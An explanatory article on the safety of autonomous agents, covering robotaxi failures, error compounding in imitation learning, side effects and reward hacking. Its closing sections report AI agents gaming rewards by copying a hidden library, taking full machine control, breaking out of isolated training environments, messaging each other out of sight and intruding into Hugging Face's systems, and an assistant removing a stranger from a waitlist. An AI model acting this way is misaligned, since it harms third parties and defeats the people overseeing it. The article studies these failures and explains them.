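# Safety training and regulation for AI agents acting on their own in physical and open virtual environments

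## What autonomous agents are and where they act

An autonomous agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out over many steps towards a goal, without a person approving each step. An embodied agent acts in physical space through a machine such as a household robot or a driverless taxi. A software agent acts through computer tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a payment service.

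Many robots are not agents in this sense, and AI systems often have no body. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place embodied AI where robotics and AI overlap, which excludes both an industrial arm that has little capacity to reason and a virtual assistant that can reason but has no body. They also acknowledge that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term for what roboticists have pursued for decades. Recently, large models trained on text and images have made machines much better at navigating and acting in the physical world.

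### The agent loop

A delivery robot taking groceries along a pavement scans its surroundings several times a second with cameras and a laser scanner. Its software uses each reading to estimate what is nearby, such as a kerb two metres ahead, an approaching cyclist or a dog on a lead. From that estimate and the delivery address, the robot picks an action, such as slowing down and bearing left, and its motors carry it out. The robot has then moved, and the cyclist may have braked or the dog may have pulled towards it, so the next reading records surroundings that the robot helped to change. The cycle repeats until the robot reaches the door or somebody stops it.

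A browser agent goes through the same cycle on web pages. Suppose a user asks for a train ticket below a certain price. The agent observes a web page, as a screenshot or as the page's code, and acts by clicking, scrolling and typing. When it clicks "continue", the site loads another page, reserves a seat and starts a ten-minute timer. The agent reads the new page and chooses its next action, repeating this perhaps forty times before it has a ticket.

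This feedback separates an agent from a program that labels photographs, where a wrong label has no effect on which photograph comes next. If a browser agent selects the wrong date, it will fill in every later form for the wrong day. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) divides an embodied agent's work into perception, cognition, planning and action, and describes how a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous movement. The survey is mainly about deliberate attacks, but accidental errors can spread the same way.

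### States, policies and rewards

Researchers describe each step t of the loop in symbols. The state sₜ is everything about the surroundings at that step that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action aₜ from its action space, the set of actions it is able and permitted to take. The surroundings then move to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the training process assigns a reward rₜ, a number that scores the step. A designer might give the delivery robot 10 points for a completed delivery and subtract 1 point for every minute of delay.

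The policy π is the learned rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action; π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the horizon T is the number of steps in it. Training on rewards looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

J(π) = E[ Σ rₜ ], with t running from 1 to T

Here E is the average over all the ways an episode could unfold while π chooses the actions. Harm affects this average only if the designer includes it in the reward.

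A task's horizon greatly affects how often an agent completes it. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, independent of the other steps, finishes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since real errors come in clusters and agents sometimes recover from them, but it explains why good performance on short tasks is weak evidence of good performance on long ones.

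Agents rarely have access to the full state. They receive an observation oₜ that contains only part of it. The delivery robot's cameras cannot capture what is behind a parked van, and the browser agent can read the page but not the railway's database. Researchers call this partial observability. The policy must then depend on the history of the agent's observations and actions, π(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), instead of on the state s.

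In November 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo issued a recall over intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car had followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily hid the officer from it. Whatever the fault in Waymo's own software, a rule that used only the latest camera image could not distinguish an officer who has left from one standing behind a lorry. To do that, an agent needs memory and some expectation that people continue to exist when out of view.

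### How developers build agents

In imitation learning, developers record an expert doing a task and train the policy to do the same. The expert may drive a car, or steer a robot's arms by remote control. Each recording yields pairs of a state s and the action a that the expert took in it. Training makes those actions as probable as possible under the policy π by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over all the pairs. Developers do not have to define a reward, and the agent need not try dangerous actions to learn to avoid them. However, competent drivers seldom leave the road, so the data contain few examples of how to get back onto it, and a policy that drifts a little off the expert's path soon reaches states for which it has no example. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it encounters in use.

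In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error instead of from an expert. In a basic version, the agent runs an episode, and the training program adds up the rewards and adjusts the policy to make the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely and those in low-scoring episodes less likely. After very many episodes, this can produce skills that no person demonstrated. Because the adjustments depend only on the total reward, it can also produce behaviour that the designer would have forbidden but did not foresee. Many early episodes also end badly. A robot learning to walk falls over thousands of times, so developers of embodied agents run much of this training in simulation. Perlo and colleagues note that it remains difficult to get models trained purely in simulation to act as intended in the real world, a problem roboticists call the "reality gap".

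Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs movements. The idea comes from language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Perlo and colleagues explain that these robot models treat control as the same kind of prediction, over a sequence that mixes visual and linguistic tokens. For example, a developer can divide the range of each joint into a few hundred small steps and give each step its own token, so that the model continues "pick up the cup" with a string of joint movements. The network learns mostly by imitation. It can be applied more broadly than older robot software because what it learned about cups from text and pictures carries over to cups it has never gripped. Physical data are scarce, however. Developers have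 recently begun adding world models, components that predict how a scene will change. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), the combination compensates for poor modelling of physical rules, though this is a market analyst's judgement, given without test results.

Software agents usually consist of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as searching the web, opening a file or running a command, each with a short description. The model replies with text, and when that text has the form of a tool call, the program executes the call and appends the result to the conversation, from which the model continues. The model is the policy, and the growing conversation is the history of observations and actions. Developers train the model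 first by imitation, on enormous amounts of human writing and on examples of good answers, and then often by reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a computer can check, such as repairing a program so that it passes its tests. Compared with a delivery robot, which has a few motors, an agent with a code terminal has an unusually large action space, since it can issue any command that its computer account allows, including commands its developers never considered.

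### Open environments and operational design domains

An open environment is one whose states, people and events nobody can fully list or simulate beforehand. Streets, homes, the web and a large company's computer systems are all open environments. Chess is not, because its rules fix in advance what a position is and what can happen in it, even though the number of possible positions is astronomical. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts about a street (is it raining, is the traffic light broken, is there a ball in the road) already give more than a billion combinations, and the facts that cause trouble are often ones that nobody thought to list. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) relays analysts' assessment that changing stock and round-the-clock operation in shops expose weaknesses in robots' reliability that laboratory benchmarks do not cover.

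Engineers respond by specifying an operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, places) for which they designed an automated system. They make no claims about how it performs outside those conditions. Driverless robotaxis are "level 4" on the usual scale of driving automation. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes this level as operating without human intervention in areas and conditions defined beforehand.

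The boundary of where an agent may act can move. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had entered active construction zones. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the company then withdrew freeway rides in every market that had them, from Phoenix to Miami, but continued city rides and freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel during the tests.

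Keeping a car within such a boundary is harder than defining it. Waymo had already changed its operating conditions that month to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, Infobae reports, three of the cars drove through stretches that road crews had coned off. Rain or a city limit is fairly easy to detect, but a lane closure may be an hour old and missing from the car's detailed map. The car then has to recognise from moved cones and temporary barriers that it is about to leave its domain, and its software interprets those objects poorly.

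Software agents seldom come with an operational design domain. More often they have an authorised scope, meaning the systems, places and actions that the person responsible has allowed for a given task. What an agent is allowed to do can differ from what it was designed to handle. For example, a robotaxi may have permission to drive in fog that its designers never prepared it for, and a software agent may be capable of editing a payroll file that nobody allowed it to open.

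### Physical and virtual settings compared

Time pressure is greatest in driving. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 29 metres a second, so it would travel nearly 60 metres while a model took two seconds to compose an answer. Stopping the car to allow more time is not always safe, because a stationary car in a freeway lane is a hazard. A software agent working with web pages and files can usually pause to ask its user a question. The time pressure there is on the supervisor, who cannot read commands as fast as the agent issues them.

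Physical harm is often permanent. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a peacekeeping robot that mistakenly injures a passer-by. Backups and undo functions make many computer errors easy to fix, but an agent can also send a message, publish a private record or delete the only copy of something, and those actions cannot be undone.

Physical and virtual agents also differ in how easily they can be copied. Each additional robot costs money and takes months to build, while another copy of a software agent needs only computing power and can start within seconds. In both settings the copies usually share one policy and its faults, so a fault can affect many roads at once, unlike a single human driver's misreading of cones. Eleven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between the start of October and the recall in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers,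 2026) reports that 4,488 vehicles were recalled, the company's whole driverless fleet. A shared policy also allows one software update to correct every car, and Waymo had finished its update for hand-directed traffic before it filed the recall.

Most people around an embodied agent never agreed to deal with it. Road workers are used to making eye contact with drivers, so their unions have objected to driverless cars near maintenance crews. Robotaxis also get help from remote staff. In California, Waymo's remote staff assisted its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per hundred rides, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The other people around a software agent are out of sight. They include colleagues editing the same document, customers whose records are in the database, and strangers who wrote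 the pages the agent reads.

### The scale of use in late 2026

Robotaxis have become ordinary transport in some cities. Hubbard, citing figures from California's utilities regulator, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Nearly half of the miles its cars drove there that quarter had no passenger aboard, so ride counts understate how much driving the agents do. In China, Baidu's service Apollo Go logged about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报* that the service covers 30 cities, including places such as London where it is still testing.

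Figures for humanoid robots deserve more caution. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, and its later tally, reported by IT之家, reached 38,000 by the end of September. For the same first half, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a rival firm's estimate of about 19,100, while Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report's figure of over 40,000 from China alone. These figures are too inconsistent to support anything more precise than "tens of thousands". Shipped robots also don't necessarily work among the public. Counterpoint attributes over 60% of first-half shipments to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, and only 13% to manufacturing. The rival firm puts industrial and commercial uses above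 70%, possibly because it counts robots hired out for shows as commercial.

Software agents cannot be counted this way because they have no vehicle registrations or physical shipments to track, and a company may run three copies in the morning and several thousand by the afternoon. The number of customers or firms that have adopted them does not show how many actions the agents take or what those actions can affect.

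## Why agents that pass their tests fail when conditions change

A test result is an average over the situations in the test. If an agent later works in different situations, that average no longer describes its performance, even if the testers measured everything correctly.

Let e(s) be the chance that a policy picks a wrong action in state s, and p(s) the frequency of s in the training and test data. The error rate in the test is Σ p(s) e(s). In use, states occur with different frequencies, q(s), so the error rate becomes Σ q(s) e(s). Training lowers e(s) mainly where p(s) is large, because corrections there improve the score most. In states that never occur in the data, e(s) doesn't affect the score, so training does nothing directly to lower it.

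Suppose a delivery robot mishandles half of its encounters with wheelchair users, who make up one in 10,000 of its test encounters. The fault adds 0.005 percentage points to the measured error rate, which nobody would notice. If the company then sends the same robot, unchanged, to the streets around a hospital, where one encounter in 100 is with a wheelchair user, the fault adds 0.5 percentage points.

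Distribution shift can come from a new district, the first snow of the year or, for a browser agent, a website redesign. It can also come from the agent's own earlier mistakes.

### Why small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of imitating an expert can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (complete failure). Let C(π) be the expected total cost of an episode under the learned policy π, and C(π*) the same for the expert. Let ε be the policy's average chance of departing from the expert's action, measured only in states that the expert visits. The result, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate, is:

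C(π) ≤ C(π*) + εT²

To see why, consider the policy's first mistake. Until then it has done exactly what the expert would do, so it is still in states that the expert visits, and its measured error rate applies. If that rate is εₜ at step t, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After the mistake the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, where the measurement gives no information. In the worst case it fails at that step and at every later one, T − t + 1 steps in all. Adding up the possibilities gives:

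extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = T × εT = εT²

The last step holds because the T values of εₜ average ε.

With an average error rate of ε = 0.001 per step and a task of T = 100 steps, an agent that recovered immediately from each mistake would have an expected εT = 0.1 extra failed steps per run. If mistakes compound, the upper bound is εT² = 10. The agent reaches this bound only if all its errors occur at the first step, so that one run in ten fails from start to finish. If errors are equally likely at every step, the expected number is about 5, still fifty times the figure without compounding. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40.

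Errors can compound in this way. Ross and colleagues cite the example of a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. The program always receives the correct previous item in training, but in use it receives its own last prediction, so one error makes the next input wrong. With the same ε and T, the formula they give yields about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 items.

The bound is uninformative for very long tasks. Once T exceeds 1/ε, it is larger than the greatest possible cost, which is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states it as the smaller of T and εT². It is also too pessimistic where mistakes are easy to undo. A car can easily recover from drifting towards the edge of its lane, but not from hitting somebody. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross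 and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uεT, provided that ε is measured in the states the policy itself reaches. With u = 3, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.3. Getting a low error rate in those states usually requires human demonstrators to correct the agent there, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* constructs tasks on which even an expert available on demand brings no improvement.

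### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Each error left the rest of the software with a more unusual situation to handle, although the theorem about imitation does not apply directly to a car with separate software for tracking, prediction and collision detection. This matters more in software that controls machines than in other software because, according to *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), physical motion can amplify a failure before anything corrects it.

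The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had just set off side by side from a traffic light when a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because its learned predictor forecast that she would be out of the way before the car arrived. She did leave its lane, but then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path. The software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that the two might collide.

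The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second, the Cruise software lost track of her and from then on recognised her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it. Braking at once would have avoided her, but the car sped up slightly and issued its brake command half a second later. It hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and ran over her.

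The collision detector classified this as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again to pull out of traffic and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about six metres. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software never identified them. The car stopped early only because a slipping wheel triggered a degraded driving mode; otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Remote staff connected while it was already moving.

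The technical investigators found no conventional hardware or software fault. They conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without looking. Cruise's staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Koopman disputes this, since at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. A regulator suspended Cruise's operations, and the company closed its public robotaxi service for an extended period. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that the car would have avoided the dragging if it had waited for a remote operator's confirmation before moving.

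### Confidence in unfamiliar situations

A learned policy can confidently label an event "side impact" even if its training data contained nothing like that event. A typical network scores each answer on a fixed list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the list has no "none of these" option, the network has to divide all the probability among the listed answers, even when none of them fits.

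With two possible answers, the model converts their scores into a probability using p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. Training raises z for inputs that lie far to one side of the border between the two answers. Ordinary training does not lower z again for inputs unlike the training examples, so a very strange input can receive more confidence than any familiar one. The 99.995% would be meaningful only for inputs that resemble the training data, where developers can check how often answers with that probability are right.

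Developers can add detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but the agent must also respond sensibly when they detect one. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Perception had worked, and the fault was in how the software chose an action under uncertainty.

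Waymo first changed the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive. The same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent software fix when it filed the report in May.

### Rare events in a large fleet

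Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about once a century. Waymo's fleet would encounter it about twice a week, based on the estimate of two million miles a week in NHTSA's *Investigation* of a Waymo car that drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Based on that mileage, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar bus incidents had already happened.

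Driving more test miles still leaves gaps, because some rare events call for a manoeuvre that the developers never built. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site drawing on TechCrunch, describes a Waymo car stranded on a Californian freeway during a grass fire in August 2025. Police were directing traffic to turn back along the freeway, but the car could not do this, and an officer spent about half an hour moving it by hand.

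The same site includes the San Francisco power failure of December 2025 in this pattern of stranded cars, but this is weak evidence for what happened that day. In general, a few remote staff can serve a large fleet if each car sends them questions only occasionally. When a power failure puts out many traffic lights at once, the questions arrive together and cars wait in the road for answers. A test with one car at one dark junction would not reveal this delay.

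### People and objects the agent cannot see

The collision behind Waymo's recall over hand-directed traffic happened on 8 May 2026, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car enthusiasts' summary of the filing. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. A crash report to NHTSA from Austin, Texas, that month probably describes the same event. It records a speed of 8 miles an hour, property damage and no reported injuries. Waymo changed its software between mid-September and 6 November.

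Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows why the software must account for whether the car's view is blocked. Suppose the software estimates a 95% chance that the officer is still directing traffic. If the view is clear and the detector finds 99% of the officers in view, failing to detect one lowers the probability to about 16%. If a lorry blocks the view, the car would detect nobody whether or not the officer was there, so the probability should stay at 95%. Software that treats both cases as "no officer detected" will drive on in both.

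Partial observation also affects how fast a car should go before a hazard appears. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA's investigation notice, she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, gave a different account in its preliminary findings. According to the summary in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the NTSB found that she got out of the last of five queueing vehicles and crossed in front of it.

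*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) includes a statement from Waymo that its car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 to under 6 miles an hour before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. That comparison covers only the reaction after she came into view, and the car may well have reacted better. But a driver who expected children among the parked cars might have arrived more slowly. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about four metres to stop from 17 miles an hour and about one and a half from 10. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at such hours, including how well they keep to speed limits.

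### People who adapt to the agent

The transition probabilities P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) depend partly on how other people react to the vehicle. In most driving data, people are reacting to human drivers. Once robotaxis are common, people learn how they drive and behave differently around them, so the probabilities change even if the streets and the policy stay the same. For example, a pedestrian who has learned that the cars always brake may step out sooner, and a simulator built from older recordings would not include that behavior.

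There is little direct evidence of how far this adaptation has gone. Blad reports one clear instance: Atlanta's school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a scheduled stop. If the drivers take more care, fewer children will be at risk, and the accident figures will improve even though the cars have not. Adaptation can therefore make an agent look safer than it is, as well as cause it to fail. A safety record from a city where people have learned to be wary may not carry over to a city where the cars have just arrived.

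### Updates that undo earlier tests

Waymo traced some of its cars' failures around school buses to a software update. In the United States, drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove past the stop arm.

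The feature for priority vehicles had not changed, but it had passed its tests using the old predictor's output, and the new predictor gave it different input. This is a distribution shift between components of the same system, and testing each component separately may not reveal it. It may also not show up in the average error rate. If school buses make up 0.1% of test scenes and the failure rate in those scenes rises from zero to 30%, the total error rate rises by only 0.03 percentage points. If the same update lowers the total error rate by slightly more than that through improvements in other scenes, the total will fall despite the new failures.

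Waymo identified the fault in October after an increase in such incidents and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The August release may not explain the whole problem, because Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a count that starts three months earlier.

In continual learning, an agent keeps training after its release, so its behavior can change at any time. A neural network stores its skills in shared numerical weights, and adjusting them for recent experience can damage skills that the agent has not been using. A robot that spends a summer learning to sort parcels may get worse at stopping for a child, and its original certificate would not apply to the changed policy. Developers can limit this by mixing old examples into the new training and repeating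 the full set of tests before releasing each update, though the tests cover only the situations that people included in them.

### Repairs that fail in new circumstances

Testing a software update against the fault it was meant to repair does not show that it stops the same behaviour from arising in another way. On 12 January 2026, two months after the school-bus fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading pupils. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and another followed the Waymo. The software had requested help when uncertain, as a cautious design should,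 but the assistant gave the wrong answer.

Later that month, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, including at least four since the November update. Waymo maintained that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who it said committed over 10,000 violations a year in Austin before the school district reduced the number. These totals can't settle the comparison without the number of school buses each group encountered.

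In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had stopped its robotaxis from running school bus stop signs. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency acted because most of the known incidents came after the fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has improved the software significantly and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

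Waymo's cars also repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes and roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which the cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

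The school-bus fault also involved priorities. Keeping clear of a bus and staying put for a bus are both sensible rules, but they conflicted. Tests of single rules do not reveal such conflicts, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of rules. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, and varying the road, light or traffic adds more cases to test.

Waymo's June update made its cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority over other hazards and slowed the cars wherever they detected a possible zone. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June. In October and November, cars again entered closed lanes, and one tried to get round a police car that was holding back traffic. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" when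 it banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo had not finished a remedy when it filed the new recall.

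## Why agents cause side effects and exceed their task

An agent can also do harm in conditions it handles well, because of the goal its designers gave it. Suppose a household robot earns 10 points for reaching a door and loses 0.1 points for every step. If it takes the direct route, it knocks over and breaks a vase, but it needs only five steps and earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 points. If it goes around the vase, it needs nine steps and earns 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 points. The robot therefore learns to break the vase, and more practice makes it do so more reliably.

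The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the surroundings that the task did not call for and that did not affect the reward. The robot will take the longer route only if the penalty for breaking the vase is more than 0.4 points, the amount it loses by taking four extra steps. If each step loses k points and the detour adds d steps, the robot will break anything whose penalty is below kd. Uncertain damage needs a larger penalty. If the direct route breaks the vase only one time in ten, a 2-point penalty lowers the expected total by just 0.2 points, so the penalty would have to be more than 4 points to make the robot take the detour. Removing the step deduction does not protect the vase either, because both routes then earn 10 points and the robot has no reason to prefer the careful one.

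*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early account of this kind of failure, defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world systems. It sorts five research problems by where the fault originates. Side effects and reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend, come from a wrong objective. Unsafe exploration and distribution shift arise in the learning process. The fifth problem is how to supervise an agent when frequently evaluating the right objective would take too many resources.

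### Unstated norms

A designer can penalize an agent for breaking a vase. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) repeats, that a complex environment has too many kinds of things an agent could damage for anyone to write a penalty for each. To avoid such damage, the agent would have to know how much everything around it matters compared with its objective, including things left out of the reward.

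For a long time, researchers could avoid harmful side effects by keeping their agents in safe places. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) describes how researchers who evolve robot controllers by mutation and selection often design experiments so that the robot cannot damage anything important. This protection ends once the robot works among people or in an open environment. General penalties for changing the surroundings already existed in 2019. However, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a simulated world for measuring side effects, argued that these penalties needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

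Many unstated norms protect other people. In a case that became public in August 2026, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the system's normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The booking system did not stop one customer from cancelling another's place, and the assistant removed a stranger from the list.

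The man's request gave no weight to the stranger's place, just as the robot's reward gave none to the vase. A human assistant would probably have understood that "move me up the list" did not include removing the stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, connects the case with "specification gaming", its term for meeting an objective technically while going against what the user meant. A specialist interviewed by Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, blamed the combination of the user's goal, the agent's autonomy and the gym's broken authorisation. The broken authorisation made the removal possible but does not explain why the assistant chose it.

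### Irreversible actions

ASD notes that the assistant could not put the stranger back on the list. Whether an agent can undo an action matters a great deal when it is unsure what people value.

Suppose the household robot estimates a 10% chance that the owner cares about the vase, in which case breaking it would lose the owner 20 points. The expected loss is 2 points, far more than the 0.4 points gained by taking the short route, so the robot should walk around the vase. If the obstacle is a pile of magazines that the robot can restack at a loss of 0.3 points, it can take the short route even if the owner is certain to mind the mess. The robot in the original example makes neither calculation because its reward doesn't account for uncertainty about what matters.

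*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes a simple test for side effects from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of small simulated environments. The agent has to get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its surroundings. The designer can work out which changes are irreversible in a grid of squares, but in a company's computer systems this may depend on permissions, since an agent that can cancel a booking may be unable to restore it.

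### Reward hacking

An agent that causes a side effect may still have done its task properly. An agent that hacks its reward has not.

An OpenAI technical report from August 2026 gives an example from the company's own training runs. OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. Instead, it found a way to reach the original and copied it. The copy matched exactly and earned a reward, so training made that behaviour more likely.

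Training that depends only on the reward favours cheating whenever cheating is more likely than honest work to earn that reward. If the task is impossible, honest work never earns the reward, so training can't reinforce it, and even a cheat that works once in a thousand tries is a better strategy.

Tasks can become impossible by accident. In another OpenAI training run, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a site that didn't let it set the time. The agent searched widely through its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI later searched the agents' written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model and found that this kind of probing became more frequent as the run went on.

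Developers cannot simply punish every shortcut. OpenAI reports that most of the cheating it finds is looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. This is often good practice for a programmer at work, so the agent has to learn from context when it is forbidden.

### Unsafe exploration

Unsafe exploration is harm caused by the trial and error of reinforcement learning itself. Suppose a robot passes the top of a staircase 1,000 times during training. On 5% of those passes it moves in a random direction, and one of the four possible directions is down the stairs. It will fall about 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 12.5 times, even if the policy it has learned so far would never choose the stairs. These falls do no damage if the robot is trained in a simulator.

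Software agents often train with real tools, and their experiments can reach real systems. In May 2026, according to OpenAI's report, an agent training without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. It tried to get online by attacking the internal server that supplied its software packages, but failed. Five days later, another agent looking for a missing file used a login token that a customer of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed on the web. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package server.

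### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, the same kinds of behaviour led to a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. It kept the agents in an isolated environment and switched off the filters its products use to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped that environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

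The scale is known mainly from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

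OpenAI names impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages between agents as the causes. In OpenAI's testing, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

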